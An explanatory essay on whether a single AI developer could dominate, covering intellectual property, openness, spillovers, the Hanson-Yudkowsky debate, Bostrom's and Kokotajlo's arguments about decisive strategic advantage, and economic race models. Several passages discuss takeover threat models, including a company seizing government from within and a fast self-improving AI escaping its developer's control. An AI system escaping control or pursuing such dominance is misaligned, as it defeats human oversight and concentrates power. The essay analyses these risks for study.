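# How intellectual property, openness and the way software is made affect whether one AI developer dominates

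## What dominance by one AI developer means, and what bears on it

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their main products are large language models, programs that answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. To make one, a developer uses specialised chips to process a very large amount of text and adjust billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until the program predicts the text well. The most capable models at any given time are known as the frontier.

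People disagree about whether one of these companies could get far ahead of the others and stay there. An internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", argued that nimble developers working in the open would beat the big laboratories because adapting a freely available model was getting cheaper so quickly. In *Old Moats for New Models*, the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a few large firms to control the industry. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "dominance" means.

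### Three things called dominance

In its plainest sense, dominance is a lead in capability, where one developer's best model can do things that no rival's model can. Researchers usually express this lead as a lag, the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. A lag of several years probably amounts to dominance, but one of a few weeks hardly does.

Economists tend to use "dominance" to mean a large market share together with power over prices. A firm has that power when it can charge more, or offer worse terms, and still keep most of its customers because they have no better alternative. Market share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by use or by revenue. Open models, which anyone can download and run, account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about four percent of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures in Tech Policy Press'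 *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*.

A decisive strategic advantage is a much bigger thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a lead, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt his definition and apply it to companies as well as states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a newer definition, which requires that the holder can get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A lead that rivals would erase in two years might therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. Patell and Guest also doubt that AI can confer such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it finds acceptable, and that would require a demanding set of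 technical conditions.

A firm can have one of these without the others. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still have considerable market power in synthetic insulin more than two decades after the formulation patents expired, which Azoulay and colleagues attribute to brand, distribution and related assets. Yet other firms know how to make synthetic insulin, and there is no serious concern that either company will take over the world. Conversely, a laboratory that trained the best model and kept it for its own staff would lead in capability but have no sales from it.

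People who worry about dominance often suppose that one kind leads to another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a developer whose AI systems could replace human workers might gain a large economic advantage without making its models more capable, and might then use that advantage to establish stable control. In a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an economically dominant firm would more probably have its assets confiscated by force than succeed in seizing the world's resources. He made an exception for a rapid jump in capability that surprised most of the world. Neither claim is based on data. Christiano's seems the safer guess as long as governments control the armies and can see a developer's lead coming, so much depends on how suddenly that lead would appear.

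### What a rival could take

A frontier developer has six kinds of assets that a competitor would want, each protected by a different mix of law and secrecy.

- Ideas, such as a new network design or a better training method. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited term in return for publishing how the invention works. Patents do little to protect frontier models from imitation, Azoulay and colleagues argue, because much AI research may be too abstract to qualify and the patent office moves more slowly than the field does. Mostly, developers protect a good idea by keeping quiet about it.
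- Code. Copyright covers a program automatically from the moment someone writes it. It forbids copying the text of the program, but a rival who understands the method can write fresh code that does the same job.
- Training data. Other people own the copyright in much of the text, so what the developer guards is its selection, cleaning and mixing. It treats these as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that the law protects only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.
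- Trained weights. They amount to a very large file, and whoever has the file can run the model without paying to train it. Developers who keep their weights private rely on computer security first and trade secret law second. Those who publish them can attach a licence. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 model, for example, makes any company with more than 700 million monthly users ask for separate permission, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, note.
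- Model outputs. Every customer receives these, so secrecy cannot cover them, and a rival can use them to train a model of its own, a practice called distillation. Developers turn to contract here and write restrictions into their terms of service. They can also hold part of the output back: OpenAI does not show customers the raw reasoning text that its reasoning models generate. DeepSeek goes the other way, and its licence for the R1 model expressly permits distillation.
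- The know-how of staff. Non-disclosure agreements bind people who leave. Non-compete agreements, which stop them from joining a rival for a time, are void in California, where several of the largest American developers are based.

Know-how may be the hardest of the six to steal without hiring someone who has it. People learn to choose the settings for a training run, or to work out why one has gone wrong, through trial and error, and the lessons seldom get into textbooks. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but the technique spread slowly, through long apprenticeships with the pioneers.

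The paper finds that pioneering firms can keep a good deal of critical knowledge to themselves, more through secrecy and craft than through patents. Yet its central claim is that neither formal intellectual property nor secrecy will durably keep innovative newcomers out. Both can be true if secrecy does little more than delay newcomers. The paper leans towards this view, expecting that as AI talent becomes less scarce, engineers who change jobs will carry the knowledge with them. The length of the delay depends partly on the courts, which are still deciding how several of these protections apply to AI.

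### Degrees of openness

Nearly everyone who studies openness closely objects to sorting models into "open" and "closed", as commentators often do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom called openness a vector with several dimensions, each a matter of degree. He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of the time fell well short of the maximum, since none had installed always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on research meetings. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* similarly treats openness as the degree to which outsiders can access, modify and inspect a model's weights, data, code and documentation.

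A release helps competitors to the extent that it saves them work. They can learn from a published paper what succeeded, but they still have to write the program, find the settings that the paper left out and pay for the training run. Published code saves them from writing the program. Published weights save them the training run, which can be enormously expensive, and let them run and alter the finished model on their own machines. A model whose weights are published is called an open-weight model, whether or not its maker also releases the data and code. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. If the developer also publishes the training data, which few commercial developers do, outsiders with enough computing power can try to rebuild the model from scratch.

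Access also comes in degrees. The AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman distinguishes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma quote her list in *Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft of their article. Anthropic's Claude is in the middle of the scale, because outsiders can use it and build products on it but cannot obtain its weights.

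A reader therefore learns rather little from the label "open source". DeepSeek's R1 has a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification, but its training data remain private. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B but declined to describe the data, citing competition. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University scored ten leading models on a hundred indicators of transparency. The median score was 37 percent and the top score was 54 percent, and the highest scorers were models that their makers called open.

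### Why knowledge spreads and profits may not

Economists call knowledge non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Once an algorithm is public, a thousand laboratories can use it at once, at almost no extra cost. A chip, by contrast, can do only so many calculations in an hour, and while one laboratory is using it another cannot.

This makes spillovers possible, in which others use knowledge that one developer produced without paying its full value. The best-known case in AI is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Google researchers described it in a freely available paper in 2017, and others built on it, including OpenAI with its GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models.

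Appropriability, the counterpart of spillovers, is how far an innovator can keep the value of its innovation from imitators. An old argument in economics holds that firms will invest less in research if they cannot profit from the results. On that argument alone, heavy spillovers would slow the leader as well as help the followers. But Bostrom lists several reasons why firms do research even when others can copy it. Copying takes time, so the originator gets a head start. Talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a firm that lets them publish finds it easier to hire them.

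He also points to absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use what others discover, which it gains by doing its own research. Anyone can download a paper on a new training method, but it is far more useful to a laboratory that has trained large models before. Spillovers from the frontier may therefore reach a few capable followers quickly and everyone else slowly.

Complementary assets, the scarce things a firm needs to profit from an innovation, also bear on dominance. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach deep ore. Even if other companies copy the technique freely, the inventor still gains because it owns some of the deep ore. In AI, the nearest equivalent to ore is computing power, though Azoulay and colleagues count six complementary assets, including private training data and the capacity to serve a model to millions of users. They cite Meta's plan to install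 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly ten billion dollars at retail prices. Even if Meta gave away the weights of every model it trained on those chips, it would still control the machines that train the next one.

Bostrom reasons that if openness gave every developer the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers could then work near the frontier, but those with the most chips would still have an advantage.

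### Compounding against leakage

A leader's advantages can reinforce themselves. Users generate data that improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. The leader can spend its revenue on chips, and a capable model may help develop its successor. Patell and Guest, writing about countries, mention the possibility that a small initial lead would grow much larger in this way. Meanwhile, the leader's knowledge spreads through papers, departing employees, released weights and the outputs of its products. The central question is whether the leader's advantages grow faster than its knowledge spreads.

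An example with invented numbers shows why the answer matters. Suppose that each year the leader adds six months to its lead, and followers then close half of the gap. The lead settles at six months, because six plus six, halved, is six again, so one company stays ahead but never pulls further away. Now suppose that the lead itself speeds the leader up, so that each year the gap multiplies by two and a half before the followers halve it. The gap then grows by a quarter every year, without limit. If the gap multiplies by only one and a half before it is halved, it shrinks by a quarter every year and the followers catch up.

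Three influences affect both speeds: the law that protects ideas, data and models; the norms and commercial choices that lead developers to publish or withhold their work; and the way they produce software, including how much of it they share, build in-house or leave to AI. The evidence is of very different kinds. Strategic arguments and mathematical models show what would follow from certain assumptions. The historical and legal record shows what developers have published or withheld, and what the courts have let them protect. There are also investigations into signs that one company trained its models on another's outputs, benchmark tests of how long followers take to catch up, data on market shares and prices, and observations from inside the companies of how much AI speeds up their own research. Only the arguments and models address a decisive strategic advantage, since the measurements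 all concern capability, markets or the pace of work.

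## Strategic arguments about when one project pulls ahead

Long before there were frontier models to measure, people argued about whether one AI project could leave the others behind, reasoning from economics, evolution and the history of technology. In 2008 an economist and an AI theorist debated whether improvements to an AI would spread or stay with whoever made them. In a paper first circulated in 2016, Bostrom examined how the race would change if developers shared their methods. One writer argued in a 2019 essay that a lead of a few months might be enough to dominate the world, but he later found a serious mistake in his reasoning.

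### A debate about whether improvements spread

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on making very advanced AI safe, argued for weeks on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" was their nickname for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

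Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and carries on until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and that a few brilliant early ideas could not make up for the lack of them.

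He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when firms start with unequal resources, when past wins help a firm win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when legal barriers keep firms from sharing information. It is narrower when information leaks, when common standards let rivals use what has leaked, and when firms buy their inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to produce. He said he focused mostly on recursivity and the advantage from past wins.

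Yudkowsky reasoned that, until now, whatever did the improving had itself stayed much the same. Human brains produced science and machines, but science has not redesigned the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be improving the thing that does the improving. He compared the change to an investor who starts reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, so that wealth which used to rise in a straight line now compounds. He also compared it to a pile of uranium, in which the reaction dies away if each fission sets off fewer than one further fission on average, and keeps growing if the average is even slightly above one. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, because only a narrow range of speeds would look gradual to people watching.

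None of this produces a single winner if everybody's AIs improve together, so Yudkowsky also argued that improvements would not spread. He pointed to the AI of 2008, when nearly every project had its own architecture (the basic design of a system) and researchers hardly ever moved learned knowledge from one system to another. Two AIs that had each learned about apples would store the knowledge in forms the other could not read, and a clever change to the code of one would be useless in the other. He concluded that improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, "are likely to stay local". His argument would still hold if the process took two years rather than a week. Hanson observed that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard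 of.

Hanson thought the variety of designs only showed that the field was young. New technologies first appear in many styles, such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on a few. Once they settle, an improvement made in one place becomes useful in others, and "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups" that share. He also looked at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he considered the three times when growth had jumped suddenly and stayed high. Each time, the gains spread more evenly than the time before. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

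By 2011 Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general might be. If there are many large ones, and one team builds an AI around the first, that AI might find the next insight faster than all the other teams combined, even if they pooled their results, and then use it to find another. Hanson accepted the logic but thought such insights were very rare, because research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans came to dominate completely. Hanson answered that the decisive human advantage was culture, the ability to accumulate insights and pass them on. If he is right, the best example of one species pulling ahead of its relatives depended on sharing insights,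 though only within that species.

### How their predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky also took positions on smaller questions, some of which can now be checked. Hanson admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it nearly worthless. Yudkowsky was right, since today's language models do not use it.

Hanson did much better on whether designs would converge. The leading models are neural networks, and most are transformers, so an improvement to the transformer helps nearly everyone who builds language models and often people who work on images and speech. He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one. But the rapid progress that began around 2012 came largely from running fairly old methods on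 far more powerful hardware. Hanson had written in 2011 that most successes in AI came from this.

People still disagree about whose predictions held up better. Yudkowsky believes that events went even further in his direction than he had claimed. He had expected one architecture to handle many kinds of task, while Hanson expected a large population of specialised systems, and it took less complexity to get there than even Yudkowsky had thought. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, as evidence that centuries of accumulated human knowledge offer little protection against a fast-learning machine. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models are evidence for Hanson's side on this point, since they learn from a large fraction of everything people have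 written. On hardware, Yudkowsky's defenders say that modern methods might have worked tolerably well on the machines of 2008 if anyone had known them, so the field mainly lacked ideas, but nobody can rerun the period to check.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about whether improvements would stay local, which is the question in their debate that matters most for dominance. Engineers can merge two neural networks by averaging their weights, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained model. Knowledge passes much less easily between models that different companies trained separately, apart from what one model can learn by training on the other's outputs. Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held up rather well for trained models. Methods spread more easily, because researchers can read a paper or hire someone who knows the technique, then build it into their own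 system. That has been enough to keep several companies near the frontier, which is roughly what Hanson expected. It might stop being enough if AI systems came to do most of the research inside one company and the results never reached anyone who could publish them or change jobs. People inside the companies can now observe whether progress comes in small or large steps, which neither man could do in 2008.

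The importance of hardware also complicates Hanson's success. It makes Yudkowsky's small project in a basement look unlikely, but it also excludes most of Hanson's large community of contributors, at least from training the biggest models. Even if ideas spread to everyone, they may be useful mainly to the few who can afford the hardware to apply them.

### Openness and the room to slow down

When Bostrom wrote about openness in 2016, it was normal among leading AI developers. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and the newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its name. Bostrom expected shared algorithms to bring more developers close to the frontier, making it harder for any one of them to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, gave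 this as a reason for the project, saying the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI.

Bostrom's slides for a January 2017 talk, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, give rough figures for how openness affects the leader's advantage. He guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and no time ahead with complete openness. He put question marks after the first two figures and offered no data for any of the three.

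If developers have equally good algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power. Bostrom thought this would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and power. He assumed that computing power was fairly widely distributed around the world, that anyone with money could buy it, and that governments could control it to some extent. Algorithmic breakthroughs are much less predictable, and he judged that one company or a small group of people was more likely to make a critical one than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. His reasoning implies that secrecy is more likely than openness to let one developer dominate, but this depends on computing power being widely distributed. If a handful of firms owned most of the machines capable of training a frontier model, sharing algorithms would leave those firms ahead.

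Bostrom was more worried that openness would shrink the leader's lead, leaving a careful developer less time to work on safety. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months after it is otherwise complete. A developer with a two-year lead could do the work and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a three-month lead would finish three months behind a rival that skipped it. A safety method that makes the AI slower creates the same problem, and Bostrom considers a case in which the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Researchers have also modelled this trade-off mathematically.

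Someone who mainly fears concentrated power should want small leads, while someone who mainly fears an uncontrolled AI may want a responsible developer to have a large one. Bostrom leaned towards the second view when he considered the danger of human extinction. In the slides, he recommended openness for now and preparing for trusted leading groups to pool their research later, withholding it from others until sharing was safe.

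The effect of openness also depends on what developers disclose. If they reveal what their systems can do, a government can see when and where to step in, so the state is more likely to take over a leading project. Publishing their science and code lets more groups in more countries build advanced AI and leaves less for any government to seize. Bostrom also saw some value in binding promises to share, because a developer that expects to benefit even if it loses the race has less reason to cut corners to win.

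### How sharing can help a small group

Bostrom described a way in which openness could help a small group win everything, although the arguments so far seem to show that it makes dominance harder. Under complete secrecy, each project has to make every discovery itself, and only a large organisation has much hope of doing that. With openness, all projects start from the same published ideas, so the winner may be whoever adds the last missing piece, which a small group has a reasonable chance of finding.

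A footnote in his paper gives a simple model of this. Building the AI takes k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at random, at an average rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), where e^(−ry) is the chance of not having found it. The lone researcher needs all k ideas and finds each independently, so the chance of success is p^k. A group of n people who pool their work finds ideas n times as fast, so its chance of having a particular idea is q = 1 − e^(−rny) and its chance of success is q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

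Suppose an idea takes a hundred researcher-years on average and everyone works for ten years, so ry = 0.1. Then p is about 0.095 and, for a group of ten, q is about 0.63.

| Ideas needed | Chance for a lone researcher | Chance for a group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 times |

When only one idea is missing, a group with ten times the people has a 6.6-fold advantage rather than a tenfold one, because its members sometimes find the same thing twice. Each further missing idea multiplies the advantage by another 6.6, because members can combine what they find. If the same ten people worked separately and in secret, the chance that at least one of them would find a single missing idea would still be 63 percent, so they would lose nothing by working alone. But with three ideas missing, the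 chance that any one of them would find all three is less than one percent, compared with 25 percent for the group working together. They may well have every idea between them, but no single person does. If they published their ideas as they found them, the chance that someone could finish the AI would return to 25 percent, and any of the ten could be the one to do it.

Under the same assumptions, in a race with no time limit, a lone researcher beats a group of ten to a single missing idea one time in eleven. If each side must find three ideas in secret, the lone researcher wins only about one time in 110. In this example, sharing all but the last idea makes the lone researcher's chances ten times better.

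Bostrom thought this would matter most if computing power were already plentiful and only a final software invention were missing. A small group that found it might then overtake everyone else before they could react. If hardware were the bottleneck instead, openness would favour those who already owned the most hardware. He did not know which would be the case, so he did not conclude whether openness would strengthen or weaken established powers.

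He called the footnote model too simple to be realistic. In it, every idea is equally hard to find, and finding one doesn't help with the next. Ten people get exactly ten times as much done as one, with no time lost to coordination, and nobody leaks ideas, steals them or changes employer. The most serious omission now is probably computing power. A lone researcher who thinks of the missing idea still has to pay for a training run. Given how much hardware has mattered since 2012, the model is a better guide to who might discover something than to who could profit from it. Its other lesson, that secrecy favours large groups when ideas are rare and a project needs several of them, seems more reliable.

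### How short a lead could be enough

Suppose progress is continuous and spread over many projects, as Hanson expected, but also extremely fast. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world if it chose to. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI transforms the world, and a soft takeoff is one without sudden jumps. Kokotajlo borrowed his picture of it from Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster.

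Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs soon made those steamships obsolete too. He thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. He concluded that a thirty-year lead would have been enough for world conquest at any time since the Industrial Revolution. No country ever had one, because several great powers always advanced together and kept each other in check. But if everything happens ten to a hundred times faster, the lead needed shrinks to between three years and about four months. Technology projects often have leads of that length. The Soviet Union, for example, took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

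He expected readers to object that a project could pull away only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. In reply, he sketched a model in which each project publishes some of its innovations and hoards the others. Each project can use everything that has been published, plus its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries, so it adds to its hoard faster than its rivals add to theirs.

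Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would eventually "go quiet" and live on money from investors, parent companies or governments. This was plausible, since DeepMind was then losing its parent around a billion dollars a year. In his scenario, research would speed up enormously, while leaks and spying would continue at roughly the same rate because they depend on people and institutions. England once passed laws to keep its new industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could keep its secrets better, because an entire economy is much harder to seal. Other projects might form a coalition and share their research to keep up, but he doubted this would be easy, and a successful coalition would in effect be another project that might dominate.

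Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. The review lists factors that could change the length of a lead. Some could shorten it. A company that refuses to sell its innovations gives up income, and rivals that do sell may outgrow it. Spies, hackers and defecting staff can also take its secrets. Other factors could lengthen the lead. Hoarded innovations help only their owner, and a big company can lobby for regulations that make entry harder for newcomers. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, and a product with more users may collect more data. Given these factors, Kokotajlo had thought a lead more likely to grow than to shrink.

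He confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If research then becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival discovers 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas give the leader less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 900 ideas that its rival lacks, which would have been a thirty-year lead at the old pace. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is therefore about as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

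Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars accelerating along the same ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when it reaches the motorway. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If the leader makes only a tenth of the new discoveries it uses and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

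When one reader suggested that the essay's main claim survived the correction, Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought the correction had overturned the core argument, which now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because a lead in time is harder to keep when progress is more widely distributed. Another reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas after all, and he allowed that it might. In that case, speed makes no difference by itself. The leader needs as many hoarded ideas as before, and what matters is how much of the world's progress it makes in-house. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company. He also still thought that leaks might not speed up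 as much as research, which would help the leader, but he no longer knew whether this would offset the effect he had missed.

Christiano partly agreed with the argument. He thought that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war, but not a company. Kokotajlo answered that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the United States government from within rather than fighting it, using lobbying and activism that its technology had made far more effective.

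Even a lasting lead may be too small to let one project dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI systems ranked in numbered levels of capability. People who urge their country to race seem to assume that at some level AI lets its owner dominate anyone who is one level behind. But domination could easily require a much wider gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and rivals would have several ways to stop the gap from getting that wide. They could train on the leader's outputs. A capable state could steal the weights, since in 2025 AI companies generally reached only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth being protection against the best-resourced state attackers. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb the data centres. An AI that improved itself very quickly might open a wide gap before rivals did any of this, but it would also be more likely to escape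 its developer's control, leaving no company with the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard these points as conclusive, partly because AI may also help developers defend themselves.

### What reasoning alone can settle

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to reason about an event with no close precedent. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that many researchers had already tested, especially those from the economics of growth, because it is too easy to think up a theory in which something grows explosively. He imagined a start-up that studies many possible models of demand and finds that its sales grow explosively in a large class of them. It then tells investors that even a 0.1 percent chance of this makes the company a good bet. Investors would be right to ignore the argument, since very few million-dollar ventures return billions. Yudkowsky answered that some companies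 do grow that way. He also objected that economists' models treat the human mind as fixed, so they leave out what happens when the researchers themselves get faster. He said that many theories fit past data equally well and make different predictions only when they are extended to new situations.

Both complaints seem fair, and they apply to the later arguments too. Kokotajlo based his figure of thirty years on imaginary wars between armies of different periods, and Bostrom guessed at his gap of a couple of years. Still, the arguments have improved somewhat. Kokotajlo found his error by reasoning, without any new data, and anyone who now predicts dominance from a short lead has to explain how much of the progress the leader will make by itself. Bostrom's footnote shows why the number of missing ideas matters, even though nobody knows the number.

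Yudkowsky had accepted Hanson's entire list of factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, but the two debaters' forecasts still differed. Hanson saw less than a one percent chance that a single hand-built AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above ten percent.

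## Mathematical models of races in which knowledge leaks

Hanson and Yudkowsky could discuss the factors on their list without saying how large each one was, but anyone who writes a mathematical model has to specify those sizes. Economists began modelling research races around 1980, with patents in mind, and several turned to AI in 2026. In some of the early models, no knowledge leaks between firms, and a small lead can decide the race. Leaks make a small lead less decisive, but how much less depends on quantities that hardly anyone has measured.

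### Laggards who give up

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) imagined two firms racing for a single prize that they cannot share, such as a patent. Each firm starts at some distance from a finishing line. They take turns spending money to make progress, and the loser gets nothing back. Each firm knows its rival's position, how much its rival wants the prize, how impatient its rival is and how efficiently its rival does research.

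Usually one firm spends nothing and the other carries on as if it had no rival. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), gives the full reasoning, which works backwards from the finish. If either firm could finish in one turn for less than the prize is worth, whoever moves first wins. If firm A could do this but firm B needs two turns, A would win before B's second turn, so B doesn't start and A can take its time. Further from the finish, a firm that can afford to reach such a safe position in one turn will do so, and its rival will therefore give up. The same argument repeats back to the start. Who moves first matters only when the firms are nearly level, and under plausible conditions those cases disappear as the turns get shorter.

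Whether a firm is "ahead" depends on how much it values the prize as well as how far it is from the finish line. Vickers analyses a case where progress grows less than proportionally with spending. If progress grows with the square root of spending and both firms are equally impatient, his equations imply that a firm that values the prize four times as highly can start up to twice as far from the finish line as its rival and still make the rival give up. An existing monopolist often values the next patent more than a newcomer does, because it has a monopoly to lose, while the newcomer would probably have to share the market.

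The result is less extreme when the outcome of research is uncertain. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader still makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis has a similar model, a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead. Both firms keep competing until the end, but with much less effort once one of them leads, and the leader very probably wins.

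A firm that is behind has a better chance if it can advance before the leader notices. Vickers compares his work with a 1983 model by Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors, in which each firm buys zero, one or two steps of progress per period without seeing what the other is buying. Two steps at once cost more than two bought separately. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. A firm one step behind sometimes gambles on a double step, hoping to draw level while the leader takes one. As the periods get shorter, the leader sees the challenge sooner, and as their length approaches zero, the follower always drops out. Economists use the term "preemption" for cases like this, where a tiny head start is enough to stop anyone else from trying.

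Firms usually race more than once, so Vickers also asked which firm would value the next patent more. When competition is mild, a small improvement is worth more to a firm whose costs are only slightly above the leader's than to the leader itself, so the lead can change hands repeatedly, which economists call leapfrogging. When price competition is fierce, the leader usually has more to gain. A laggard that wins the patent can charge no more than the old leader's low cost, while a leader that wins can charge up to the laggard's higher cost. The low-cost firm therefore tends to win again and extend its advantage. By this reasoning, a price war between AI developers could help one of them become dominant.

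Patent races resemble AI development only loosely. A developer that finishes a few months behind can still sell its model, so the winner doesn't take the whole prize. More importantly, B's distance from the finish line in these models depends only on what B has spent. If A's discoveries also moved B closer to the finish line, B would have a reason to stay in the race.

### How copying changes the incentive to innovate

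*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2001) models a race in which the follower can copy the leader. The model economy has many industries, each with two firms. Every innovation cuts a firm's costs by the same proportion, and a follower must draw level before it can take the lead. A firm at the frontier with research effort x innovates x times a year on average. A follower catches up at a rate of x + h, where h is the ease of imitation, so it would eventually catch up even if it did no research. The cost of research rises with the square of effort.

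Easier copying makes a lead less valuable because the lead won't last as long, so every firm puts less effort into research. But it also brings firms level more often, and level firms do the most research, because one innovation would let either of them escape a rival that is holding down its profits. Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation usually speeds up growth, except in industries with nearly perfect competition and modest innovations, where even a little slows it. A lot of imitation always slows growth, which falls to zero as copying becomes instant.

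This example uses invented values for the simplest case, where innovations are so large that a leader never gets more than one step ahead. Only a leader earns a profit, the interest rate is 3 percent, and two level firms would each innovate about once every 2.7 years without copying. In that case, one firm is ahead 84 percent of the time, and the industry's best technology advances 0.12 steps a year. If copying alone would let a follower catch up in two years on average (h = 0.5), one firm is ahead only 34 percent of the time, and progress rises to 0.18 steps a year. If catching up this way would take one year on average (h = 1), one firm is ahead 13 percent of the time, but progress falls back to 0.13 steps a year because innovating is less profitable.

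Any amount of leakage therefore shortens leads, but leakage speeds up progress only up to a point, then slows it. Someone who wants to prevent dominance and someone who wants fast progress would both favor a modest amount of leakage but disagree about a large amount.

Aghion and colleagues also modelled a version in which catching up gets harder the further a firm has fallen behind. Leaders and firms that are level with their rivals then do more research, because a longer lead is also safer. Followers do less, and rivals are level less of the time. This version seems closer to AI, where a laboratory needs experience with large models to use what others discover. In another version, a leader can complete an innovation but withhold it so that its rival cannot learn from the product. Leaders sometimes do this, but never when the innovation puts them only one step ahead. A developer that kept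 its best model for its own staff would be using the same strategy.

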